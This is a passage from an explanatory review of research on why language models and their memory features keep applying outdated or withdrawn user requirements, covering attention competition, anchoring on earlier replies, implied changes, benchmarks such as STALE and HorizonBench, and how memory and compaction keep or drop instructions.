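A weaker result covers more models. In five of them, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, an update shifted attention toward the old value, compared with a text of equal length that had no conflicting update, even when the model answered correctly. Guo and colleagues call this shift attention drift. It happens inside the model, whereas intent drift is a fault in the work the user receives.

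To find out whether attention causes the errors, they took 120 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had failed and made a twin of each. The twin had the same numbers in the same places, but the earlier lines assigned them to other variables, so nothing competed with the current value and the model answered correctly. They then copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one. If g is the score of the current answer minus the score of the old one, the recovery is

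R = 100 × (g_replaced − g_failed) / (g_successful − g_failed).

Copying the model's internal state in late layers recovered 78.1% of the gap on average, while copying it in early and middle layers recovered nothing. Copying the keys of the old assignments recovered 49.2%, but copying the key of the current assignment widened the gap by 21.3%. The errors therefore seem to come largely from how strongly the old assignments match the question.

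Pythia-160M is small enough to test every attention head. Removing the heads that favored old values corrected 38.4% of its old-value errors on new examples, compared with 8.7% when random sets of heads from the same layers were removed. In this very small model, an update that registers correctly can still be lost later. In 82 of 121 failures, Pythia favored the current value right after the update and switched to the old one only as it processed later text. Repairing the update's key fixed 93% of failures when the question came right after the update, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came first.

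### Why several old values can outweigh the current one

Guo and colleagues explain the competition with a model that has a single attention layer and copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Let the current value have score s_c and the k old values have scores s₁, …, s_k. The temperature T sets how sharply the weights favor higher scores. Then

P(current) = e^(s_c/T) / (e^(s_c/T) + e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(s_k/T)).

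If the old values all have the same score and the current one is higher by Δ, this becomes

P(current) = 1 / (1 + k·e^(−Δ/T)).

Suppose the user has changed the budget limit four times, so k = 4. With equal scores, Δ = 0 and each of the five limits gets 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth of the attention, so the four old limits together get four fifths. The current limit gets half the attention when 4·e^(−Δ/T) = 1, which at T = 1 requires a score advantage Δ of ln 4, about 1.39. After four more changes, k = 8 and the same advantage gives the current limit only a third. Reaching half then requires an advantage of ln 8, about 2.08.

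The formula comes close to Qwen2.5-7B's results. A fixed advantage of 2 at T = 1 gives 79% accuracy with two old values and 48% with eight. Qwen's accuracy, averaged over the three text lengths, was 82% and 45%. The paper doesn't make this comparison, and it is only a rough check because equal scores would spread the errors evenly over the old values, whereas Qwen's errors clustered on the most recent ones.

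A more recent value doesn't necessarily score higher either. Many models mark position with rotary encoding, which makes the score depend on distance through a sum of waves. With a single wave that repeats every ten positions, a value at distance d scores cos(2πd/10). A current value at distance 1 then scores 0.81 and an old one at distance 5 scores −1, which gives odds of about 6 to 1 for the current value. If five more tokens come between these values and the question, the distances become 6 and 10 and the scores become −0.81 and 1. The odds are now about 6 to 1 for the old value, though the order hasn't changed. Real heads combine many waves, and a full model can learn order in other ways, so the example shows only that rotary encoding alone doesn't ensure that the newer value scores higher.

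### Redirecting attention

If attention to old values causes the errors, shifting attention to the current value should correct them. Guo and colleagues added a number β to the current value's scores in selected heads at the last position of the prompt, and subtracted β from the old values' scores. This multiplies the current value's odds in those heads by e^(2β). The adaptive version varies β with the prompt to reach a target ratio. For comparison, they tried a plain reminder that stated the current value just before the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CICM dialogues.

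| Model | No help | Attention redirected | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (adaptive) | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (adaptive) | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (adaptive) | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B (adaptive) | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B (adaptive) | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed) | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed) | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 |

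The starting scores are low partly because half the dialogues contain the ambiguous "still thinking about" mention. Even so, the adaptive version kept at least 98% of the answers that were already right, and redirecting attention to random positions improved the scores by almost nothing. These results are good evidence that attention can control the answer, including in Llama, where attention hadn't clearly differed between errors and correct answers.

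The method is much less useful as a remedy. A program first has to find the current value by matching the dialogue's fixed sentence patterns, and such a program could answer the question itself. The method also needs labeled examples for choosing the heads and access to the model's internals, and the test dialogues used the same vocabulary and templates as those examples. A reminder needs only the current value, and it worked better in every Qwen model and in Mistral. In the two Llama models, reminders still left about a third of the answers wrong, just as a correct list of requirements did not undo all the damage in the conversations described in the previous section.

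### The model's own earlier answers

A replaced requirement also remains in the work the model did while that requirement applied. Laban and Hayashi noticed that models rely too heavily on their own earlier wrong attempts. Later experiments test this by changing the assistant's messages in a conversation and leaving the user's unchanged.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real chat log. The user asked for code using UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming another such method. The model switched methods but kept a distance setting from its UMAP code, which introduced a bug. Without its earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

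Huang and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 continue 150 logged ChatGPT conversations. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged that 104 of the 729 replies (14.3%) wrongly carried something over from an earlier answer. In 39 of these, the most common type, the reply followed the earlier answer where the user's latest instruction called for something else. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length and generated the replies again, none of the 96 cases in the three main categories recurred, so length alone didn't cause them. The lack of any recurrence is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can't reuse code that is no longer there, and some of the errors might not have recurred on a second try anyway.

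Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *The Cost of Conversation* by adding a mistake instead of removing text. They asked models about videos, gave the clues over several messages, and planted a wrong answer in the assistant's earlier replies. Accuracy fell in all six models, by 2.2 points in GPT-4.1 and as much as 28.9 points in Qwen3-VL-8B.

However, deleting everything the assistant has written helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 2,973 conversations in which a user reveals a fixed request in pieces and replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. On tasks marked pass or fail, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. It helped a lot on tasks that involved calling software functions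 and hurt on tasks that involved writing code, perhaps because an earlier draft is often worth building on. Filler of the same length as the original replies had almost the same effect as the single word, so the gain didn't come from a shorter history.

Accuracy can fall sharply over many turns. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three older or smaller models on 100-turn tasks such as tracking a budget or the stock in a warehouse. With the whole conversation in context, the models' accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% in the first twenty turns, although the questions got no harder. When a correct summary of the current state replaced the history, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The summary came from a program that always had the right state, so a summary written by a model would probably help less.

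Şenol also looked for signs that would reveal the failure. The replies stayed far more coherent than accurate. In GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data on this point, repeated attempts at the same reply became more alike as accuracy fell, so a user who asked again to check an answer would probably have got the same mistake in similar words.

The two causes may reinforce each other, since every draft built on a 2,000-euro limit repeats that figure in the transcript, often closer to the next question than the user's correction is. This is a guess, because the repeated mentions in CICM came from the user. In the one study that looked for a link inside a model, Li and colleagues found that the attention an earlier reply received in Qwen3-14B didn't predict whether removing that reply would help.

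### Large reasoning models

All the evidence from inside models comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The only evidence about the large commercial models that reason at length before answering is their behavior, and they handle plain updates well. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered all 36 of the questions with 256 old values, while GPT-4o correctly answered at most four.

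Guo and colleagues also gave four reasoning models 24 booking and scheduling problems in which requirements changed, lapsed or overrode one another. When given the full history, each model chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 attempts. The remaining attempts were cut off, failed for technical reasons or gave answers in a form the grader couldn't accept, and none clearly followed an outdated requirement.

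Two other reasoning models often failed on much more complicated histories. In this test, a log records 2,048 operations that move parcels or software files among 16 slots, and the model must say what one slot holds at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and reached its length limit before answering nine others. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final contents instead of the log.

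These errors are more likely slips in a long calculation than attention drift, though Guo and colleagues present them as the old-value problem occurring in frontier models. The final contents aren't in the log, so the model has to work them out through a long chain of moves. In one failure, Opus traced 210 moves correctly and then made a mistake. Its wrong answers were items that had been in the slot earlier, but with 16 items changing places hundreds of times, that would be true of almost any wrong answer.

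The evidence on anchoring in reasoning models is mixed. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as other models when a request came in pieces. In the video test by Suresh and colleagues, o3 and Grok-4.3 lost the least of 18 models, dropping 6.3% and 8.0% from their full-request scores against an average drop of 21.8%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors in long chains of simple steps when their context includes their own past errors, and that asking them to check their work doesn't fully fix this. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that letting a model think before each step removed the effect. But those steps were lookups and additions, which are easier to redo from scratch than a half-written grant application.

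Neither account yet explains why Claude Opus 4.7 lost 40.8 points on IntentFlux, where each goal had at most five old values. Competition among so few values seems an unlikely cause, because other reasoning models handled 256 well. Anchoring is the better candidate, because the conversation contains the model's own earlier replies. Replacing those replies with neutral text, as Li and colleagues did, would show how much of the loss the replies cause.

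## Changes the user implies but never states

In most of the tests described so far, the user states the new value at some point and the model has to use it. Users can also imply a change without stating a new value, as in session 7 of the grant application, when the user remarks that things have been hectic since the partner left.

### Two forms of implied change

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, define an implied conflict between an old message and a new one by two conditions. First, the old message supports a belief about some attribute a of the user, such as where they live, and the new message makes that belief untenable. In symbols,

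mₙ ⊨ ¬vₒ(a),

where mₙ is the new message, vₒ(a) is the old value of the attribute, and ⊨ means that the conclusion follows with the help of ordinary knowledge about the world. Second, no message after the old one openly denies or corrects the belief. "I no longer cycle to work" would fail the second condition, but "I broke my leg" meets both.

In a co-referential conflict, an earlier message and a later one are about the same attribute of the user. For example, a user who said they live in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the later message changes a different attribute that the earlier one depended on. For example, a user who said they cycle to work every day might later ask how to recover after breaking a leg playing basketball. They don't mention cycling, but a commute plan for that week shouldn't involve a bike.

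The partner's departure is a propagated change. The user's remark is about who belongs to the project, and the fieldwork assignment depended on that. The partner can no longer do the fieldwork, and the conversation doesn't say who will. The departure may also affect other parts of the application, such as the partner's share of the budget. If the user had instead mentioned that the university's own field team was now booking the fieldwork trips, the change would have been co-referential, because the remark would have given a new value for who does the fieldwork. The assistant could then have replaced the partner with the field team in the work plan.

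Shared plans can go out of date in the same way. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team that changes its destination, which makes an earlier train recommendation useless even though nobody mentions the train again.

### Recognising a change and acting on it

The STALE benchmark contains 400 scenarios, each built around one implied change. A language model wrote the old and new messages, another model rejected pairs that were implausible or too obvious, and people reviewed and edited the results. Chao and colleagues expanded each message into a conversation and placed both conversations in a history of unrelated chats, up to 150,000 tokens long. They then asked three kinds of question, which for the cyclist look like this:

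- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise asks for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- An everyday request, such as "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?", mentions neither the bike nor the leg.

A language model judged whether each answer showed awareness of the change, and its verdicts matched human judgments 95.8% of the time. The table shows the pass rates of five of the tested models.

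| Model | Type of change | Direct question | False premise | Everyday request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Co-referential | 92.0 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 55.2 |
| | Propagated | 69.0 | 14.0 | 55.0 | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Co-referential | 76.0 | 4.0 | 39.0 | 31.3 |
| | Propagated | 42.0 | 3.5 | 23.0 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Co-referential | 41.0 | 1.5 | 42.0 | 22.4 |
| | Propagated | 25.0 | 1.5 | 23.5 | |
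| GPT-5.4 | Co-referential | 35.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 15.7 |
| | Propagated | 9.0 | 2.0 | 17.0 | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Co-referential | 6.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| | Propagated | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of any existing model, at 55.2%. CUPMem, a prototype memory system that Chao and colleagues built themselves, reached 68.0%. Propagated changes were harder than co-referential ones for almost every system.

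The two best models were also much better at recognising a change than at acting on it. Qwen3.5-27B recognised a co-referential change in 76% of cases when asked about it directly, but took the change into account in only 39% of everyday requests, which are most of what a user asks for in a project. An assistant could correctly say, when asked, that a partner is no longer involved, and then write a timetable that sends the partner into the field.

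Failing to find the new message doesn't fully explain this. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system that searches stored notes before answering. When its search had returned the new message, 78.6% of its answers to everyday requests were still wrong.

They also measured attention in two Qwen models, which attended little to the old conversation while reading the new one. There is therefore little evidence that the models reconciled the two before the question was asked. When the models answered everyday requests correctly, they tended to attend relatively more to the new conversation. This fits the competition between old and current values described in the previous section, but it rests on at most 20 cases per group and doesn't show what caused the errors.

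The false-premise questions lower the overall scores a lot. Without them, Gemini 3.1 Pro would average about 72%. It isn't always clear that a model should reject the premise, because the question comes after the message that implied the change. If someone says they live in Seattle after mentioning a lease in Portland, they may have moved back, or the lease may have been for a relative. But users make this kind of mistake, and the grant writer could easily ask for "the partner's timetable" out of habit.

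Scores also depend on how the task is set up. Xiong and colleagues turned STALE's propagated changes into a task where an agent rejoins a team after its four teammates have changed the shared plans. With a simple baseline method, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 70% and a DeepSeek V4 model about 22%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on STALE's original questions about propagated changes. The two versions aren't directly comparable, so the 70% isn't evidence that models have improved.

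### Six months of simulated conversations

STALE tests a single change in an otherwise unrelated history. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates six months of conversations between a user and an assistant, during which life events change the user's preferences.

Their generator first sets the user's preferences at each point and then writes conversations to match. It stores the preferences in a graph that links related ones, so a change in diet can affect restaurant choices and then plans for going out. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. If it does, a language model invents an event and gives two to five linked preferences clearly different values. A short conversation mentions the event without stating the new values. Later conversations follow the new preferences and sometimes reveal them.

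In one example, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia goes through a breakup and tells the assistant that stories and imagery help. Over the next two months, the restaurant has a fire and the owner wins a national heritage award, among other events. By then, the generator has changed the owner's preferred support from stories to step-by-step plans. In December, the owner is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The model has to choose from five replies. The correct reply gives three steps for the next day, while one of the wrong replies tells a story, which the owner used to prefer.

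The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 simulated users, and 59% of them concern a preference that has changed. The histories average about 163,000 tokens. Of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%. The average score was 26.3%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing, and ten models scored below 20%.

When Li, Paranjape and colleagues replaced the full history with ten messages, chosen by recency or by one of three search methods, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on questions about changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, less than the 22.1% expected from picking messages at random. A message about a fire doesn't look relevant to a request for encouragement, so the search misses it. Mem0, a memory product, left GPT-4.1's accuracy almost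 unchanged.

### Adding one sentence that states the change

A wrong answer on HorizonBench could mean that the model never found the relevant conversations, or that it found them and didn't infer the change. To separate these, Li, Paranjape and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and gave two newer models only the relevant conversations: the ones that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. In a second version, they added one sentence from the user to the life-event conversation, saying that the preference had changed and giving its new value. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

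| What the model reads | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5 | 42.0 |

Removing everything irrelevant didn't help either model. Adding a sentence that named the new value raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra (95% interval 14.5 to 29.5) and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon (3 to 19). A paraphrase that conveyed the value without naming it worked nearly as well, so the models weren't just matching a word in the sentence to one of the replies.

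For 109 of the 200 questions, the life event was the only evidence of the change. GPT-6 Astra got 20.2% of these right, the same as guessing, and 46.8% once the user stated the change. Gemini 4 Argon got 51.4% right without that statement and 63.3% with it, so it could often work out the change from the event alone.

The last row of the table comes from a test in which each model wrote notes of up to 400 words about the user and then answered from those notes. The notes were supposed to include any preference that had changed and why. Both models did worse than when they read the conversations directly, and they chose the old preference more often. If a model doesn't infer a change while reading, it can't write it down, and its notes then leave out the evidence it would need to infer the change later.

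### How much of the difficulty comes from the change

The matched-evidence test is good evidence that models miss implied changes. The headline score of 52.8% is much weaker evidence, because the models also did badly when nothing had changed. They averaged 27.9% on unchanged preferences and 25.1% on changed ones, a gap of 2.7 points before rounding. Even GPT-6 Astra got half of the 200 questions wrong after the user stated the change outright, so something else also makes these questions hard.

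The choice of questions helps explain how a model can score below chance. Li, Paranjape and colleagues started with 45,006 candidates and kept only those that five models all got wrong without seeing the history. This filter removes questions that a model could answer by picking the most sensible reply, but it also favors questions where the correct reply looks less natural than the others. Some replies are also unclear. When GPT-6 Astra read them one at a time with a list of the five possible preferences, it matched 81.6% to the intended one.

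Li, Paranjape and colleagues answer some of these objections. The accuracy gap between changed and unchanged preferences has a 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.2 points, and all 25 models did worse on changed preferences. When they loosened the filter to keep questions that at least three of the five models got wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points, but the gap was still 2.5 points. The gap is therefore small but probably real, and the filter has little effect on it.

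They also point out that when models choose a wrong reply, they pick the old preference 29.2% of the time on average, whereas an even spread across the four wrong replies would give 25%. However, this excess comes almost entirely from the questions that OpenAI's o3 generated, where the figure was 38.2%. For the other two generators, it was 25.7% and 24.6%.

A more basic objection is that a life event rarely determines one new preference. In another of the benchmark's examples, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct frameworks, but many chief executives presumably still enjoy Socratic discussion. Similarly, a fire and an award would not obviously make someone prefer plans to stories.

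To check this, Li, Paranjape and colleagues showed three annotators the old preference and the user's messages about the life event for 60 questions. The annotators chose which of five values described the user afterwards. Their majority choice matched the intended answer for 86.7% of the questions, and for 83.3% of those where the event was the only evidence, so the new values aren't arbitrary. But the annotators knew which preference was at issue and saw the one conversation that might have changed it, which strongly hinted that it had changed. The check shows that people can usually tell how a preference changed if they suspect that it did, but not that someone reading six months of conversations would conclude from the event that anything had changed.

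Ambiguous events can't explain most of the models' failures, because the 25 models averaged only 29.9% on the 42 questions where all three annotators chose the intended answer. Gemini 4 Argon got 76.2% of these right when given the full history and 83.3% when given the relevant conversations with the change stated. GPT-6 Astra got 33.3% and 57.1%. These numbers are rough because there are so few questions, but the best current models seem able to infer many of the clearer changes.

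### How often events change preferences

How readily an assistant should infer a change depends partly on how often such events change what people want. To study this, Li, Paranjape and colleagues had 160 people complete seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they said whether they had done it and rated the same preferences again.

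For the main estimate, an event counted as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this measure, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences (95% interval 13.2 to 21.9%). The figure depends heavily on the three-point threshold, rising to 69.6% with a threshold of one point and falling to 6.6% with a threshold of four.

The sample is narrow, since nearly all participants were under 40 and 87% reported working in data annotation or AI training. The estimate also excludes planned events that were delayed or didn't happen. Those cases could have shown how much ratings change over two weeks without the event, so some of the 17.5% may be ordinary fluctuation.

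Even if the data are taken at face value, most preferences seem to survive most events. The analysis left out events where only one of the six ratings, or all six, moved by three points or more. In the events that counted, an average of 2.6 ratings moved that far. Across all 470 events, that comes to about 8% of the preferences participants had linked to them. An assistant that always kept the old preference would usually be right about these people, but it would do badly on HorizonBench, where well over half of the questions concern a preference that has changed.

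Some implied changes rule out the old plan. A broken leg, as in STALE's cycling example, prevents cycling for a while, whatever the user's tastes, and an organisation that has left a project can't do its fieldwork. The assistant can be confident that these plans won't work, even if it doesn't know what should replace them. Other events, such as a promotion, only make some changes of taste more likely. Many of HorizonBench's changes are of this kind, so an assistant needs more evidence before acting on them.

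### Inferring a change that never happened

An assistant can also act on a change that the user never made. Suppose the grant writer mentions that the partner hasn't answered an email for two weeks, and the assistant removes the fieldwork from the work plan even though the writer still wants it. This is also intent drift, and it may be harder to spot than an outdated passage because the writer has to notice that something is missing.

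Chen and Le (2026), in *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates*, separate changes that a message establishes from changes it only suggests. If a user who drives a blue sedan says they have sold it and now drive a hatchback, the old fact is out of date. If they say they test-drove a hatchback today, it still holds. Chen and Le count a change as established only if the new message

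- concerns the same subject, attribute and scope as the old fact,
- describes something current or completed, not a plan, wish or question, and
- is incompatible with the old fact.

All of this has to hold without any unstated assumption. If an annotator needs to write "assuming..." to conclude that something changed, the change is only suggested.

Chen and Le applied this standard to 179 pairs of messages from STALE, all of which STALE treats as changes. Only 72 met it. Another 89 suggested a change, and 18 were compatible with the old fact. Part of the disagreement comes from how the standard defines a change, because requiring the same attribute excludes propagated changes. Someone with a broken leg may well go back to cycling, so a memory system shouldn't delete the fact that they cycle to work, even though it should ignore that fact when planning this week.

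Some of STALE's changes rest on doubtful assumptions. In one example of a propagated change, a user who had got used to life in Portland later mentions that dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and into their boot. STALE treats the user as no longer living in Portland, but they might be on holiday. Some of the answers it marks wrong may therefore reflect reasonable doubt about whether anything had changed.

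Chen and Le then tested software that decides whether to delete a stored fact. Jev, a model that returns a score instead of text, correctly deleted 93.1% of the facts that a later message had clearly replaced, but it also wrongly deleted 39.2% of the facts for which the message only hinted at a change. When Jev was given the user's original message for comparison and a prompt that explained the distinction, wrong deletions fell to 15.5%, but correct deletions also fell, to 77.8%. Neither version deleted anything in 141 cases where a later remark in the same conversation changed nothing.

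These rates are uncertain because language models supplied most of the labels. A person labelled 25 of the hints, mostly ones the models had disagreed on. On those 25, the more careful version deleted 48% of the facts. Some of the person's labels were not fully independent, since they closely matched answers that an AI system had filled in earlier.

Users complain both when an AI misses a change they never stated and when it infers too much. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, one participant described an AI that still treated a cold from weeks earlier as current. The same participant objected when the AI assumed that they wanted a listener more than guidance because they often confided in it. Another said the AI treated them as introverted in every situation, although they were sometimes outgoing.

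A wrong inference can also affect later work on other subjects. In one condition of *Remembered as Brief* (2026), the assistant's notes describe the user as "not good with numbers" and stressed by official paperwork, after a remark in an unrelated chat. The experiment measures how often later answers leave out critical information without telling the user. A grant writer described this way might get a budget section without the figures the funder needs.

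To catch this error, a test has to include cases where nothing changed. STALE has none, so a model that assumed everything was out of date would do well on its direct questions. HorizonBench includes unchanged preferences, but a wrong answer could mean either that the model wrongly inferred a change or that it never identified the preference. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) includes a clearer control, in which about 10% of the simulated users never change their preferences.

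## How memory carries requirements from one session to the next

Suppose the assistant realises in session 7 that the partner's departure affects the fieldwork. For the assistant to use this in session 8, a memory feature has to select the information, write it down, merge it with older entries, retrieve it and place it in the new context. Errors can occur at any of these steps. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on systems with lasting memory and found that researchers have worked more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it.

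### Selecting and writing

ChatGPT's original memory feature, saved memories, dates from April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the feature wrote entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. Such a feature would probably miss "things have been hectic since the partner left", which sounds like small talk. It might also miss the new budget limit, because the user gave it as an instruction for that day's draft and didn't ask the assistant to remember it.

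Saving a requirement to memory can also distort it. The entry "Budget limit: 3,000 euros" omits which application it belongs to and the fact that the figure replaced an earlier one. Some systems also store the assistant's words as facts about the user's work. In an example from *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), the memory product Mem0 had saved a remark about communicating with parents from one of the assistant's earlier answers. In the grant project, a system could similarly save "the budget comes to 1,940 euros" from an old draft, and the assistant might treat that total as a requirement in a later session.

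### Merging new entries with old ones

When the user raises the limit from 2,000 to 3,000 euros, the memory may already contain an entry with the old limit. In Mem0, a language model compares the new statement with similar stored entries, then adds an entry or changes an existing one. *StaleBench* (2026) describes the same process in LangMem, LangChain's memory library, where deletion is off by default. With that setting, the system can respond to "drop the survey section" only by rewording the survey entry or adding another that contradicts it.

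The result also depends on which model does the merging. *StaleBench* found that when a larger model chose "update", it rewrote the entry's text, while a smaller model marked the entry as updated but left the old text in place. With the smaller model, the budget entry would look current but still list 2,000 euros.

Memory systems can also keep information that a user has withdrawn. In tests for *LEDGER* (2026), Mem0 handled deletion requests through its ordinary update step, which kept the values users had asked it to delete. Those values later reached the model in 18 test questions and appeared in 17 of the answers.

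Replacing old text more aggressively also causes problems. *AMBER* (2026) compares web agents that rewrite their memory at each step with agents that only add to it. In the rewritten memories, an error message from a website remained after two steps in only 25.6% of runs and after five steps in 0.8%. Agents that rewrote their memory repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that kept everything. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that small errors build up as each rewrite starts from the previous one. On a stream of puzzles, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 6.8 points higher when it couldn't rewrite its stored lessons, and 26.8 points higher when it also couldn't see the old lessons while writing new ones.

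A compromise is to rewrite an entry only when new information contradicts it. *AtomMem* (2026) compared this rule with one that rewrote an entry whenever new information changed or extended it. The narrower rule led to 301 rewrites instead of 959 and to better answers on every measure. But even a correct replacement destroys information if the system keeps no history. If a grant writer asks to "go back to the original budget," the assistant needs to know what that budget was. In *LEDGER*, Mem0 correctly answered 27 of 93 questions about what had been true at an earlier date, while a model with the full transcript answered 74 correctly.

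### Retrieving an entry and placing it in the context

A memory store can return an outdated value even when it also holds the current one. *MoM* (2026) gives the example of a runner who stated a personal best of 27:12 for five kilometres and later mentioned beating "my PB of 25:50". When the runner asks for their best time, a search typically returns 27:12, because the older message is a plain statement of fact and matches the question more closely. Implied changes are even harder to find, as the failed searches in HorizonBench showed.

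A search can also return both the old value and the new one. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) loaded five memory systems with a policy that was no longer valid and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. Two of the systems returned both policies. According to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents that receive both values sometimes average them, sometimes ask the user and sometimes pick the old one. Averaging would give the grant writer a limit of 2,500 euros, which they never asked for. Storing a date and source with each entry would help the model choose, though it may not check them. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) found that models that could check only a few sources often relied on a constraint whose source had since been withdrawn.

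Giving the model the whole history instead of using retrieval doesn't solve this problem, because the history contains every old value. In *LEDGER*, the full transcript was free of wrong or outdated values for only 21.9% of the test questions.

### What users can see and edit

In late 2026, the main forms of memory differ a lot in how much control they give the user.

| Form | Who writes it | What the user can see and change |
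|---|---|---|
| Saved memories in ChatGPT | The model, sometimes at the user's request | A list of separate entries, which the user can edit or delete |
| Chat-history memory in ChatGPT | A background process | A summary that the user can correct, but which leaves some things out |
| Instruction file in a coding tool | The user | The whole file |
| Agent-written notes in a coding tool | The model | The whole file |
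| Compacted history | Usually the model | Depends on the product, and sometimes nothing |

ChatGPT has moved from the first form towards the second. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which gathers information from past chats without the user having to ask. A 2026 version keeps a broader picture of the user up to date and is meant to revise entries as time passes. After a trip to Singapore, "you're going to Singapore" should become "you went to Singapore". In OpenAI's example of a memory without this revision, a user who is back home asks for takeaway food and gets restaurants in Singapore.

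Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, in OpenAI's own evaluation, memory's accuracy over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, and its adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Despite this large improvement, it still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests.

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says users can correct the memory summary by typing or by highlighting a passage. The summary may omit details that still affect answers. A "Sources" list below a reply can show which chat, file or saved memory contributed to it, but that list may also be incomplete. An old budget limit may therefore still affect the answers the grant writer gets, even if it doesn't appear in the summary.

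Removing a requirement completely takes several steps. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the saved memory leaves the chat in place. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT mention something less often but doesn't delete the source. To get rid of the survey section, the user might have to correct the summary and delete a saved memory, the session 1 chat and an old draft in the file library. Deleting the chat would also remove the other requirements from session 1.

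The older list of entries is less adaptable but more predictable. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, because ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of past chats. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user says they used the entries as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the move to a summary very disruptive. Users can switch back to the list where the option is available. Someone who depends on a fixed page limit has good reason to save it as a separate entry that they can check and edit, although ChatGPT can also add entries on its own.

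Coding tools such as Claude Code offer that kind of control through files. The user's instructions and the model's notes are both plain text, so the user can open them and correct a line, but someone has to make the correction. If the instruction file lists a limit of 2,000 euros and the user announces the new limit only in conversation, the next session will start with the old figure unless the model's notes record the change. If they do, the session may contain both figures, a conflict that confuses agents after retrieval.

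### What compaction keeps and what it drops

Compaction also has to select what to keep, but the choice matters more because the summary replaces everything before it. Coding agents usually trigger compaction when the context window is 90 to 95% full. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied what compaction drops in 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code. A language model extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and another judged whether the next summary preserved them.

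The summaries dropped 19% of the instructions overall. They lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. A grant writer's "the budget limit is 3,000 euros" would therefore be more likely to be kept than "show me any change to the budget before you make it". The overall loss was 24.5% when measured with a different judge model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between the categories is large.

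Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't require knowing what it mustn't do. The agent can also easily recover work saved in files by reading them again. This could be a problem for withdrawn requirements, which neither this study nor the next one tested separately. After the user drops the survey, the decision may exist only as "no survey section" in the conversation, while an old draft on disk still includes the survey. An agent that loses the instruction and reads the draft could put the survey back.

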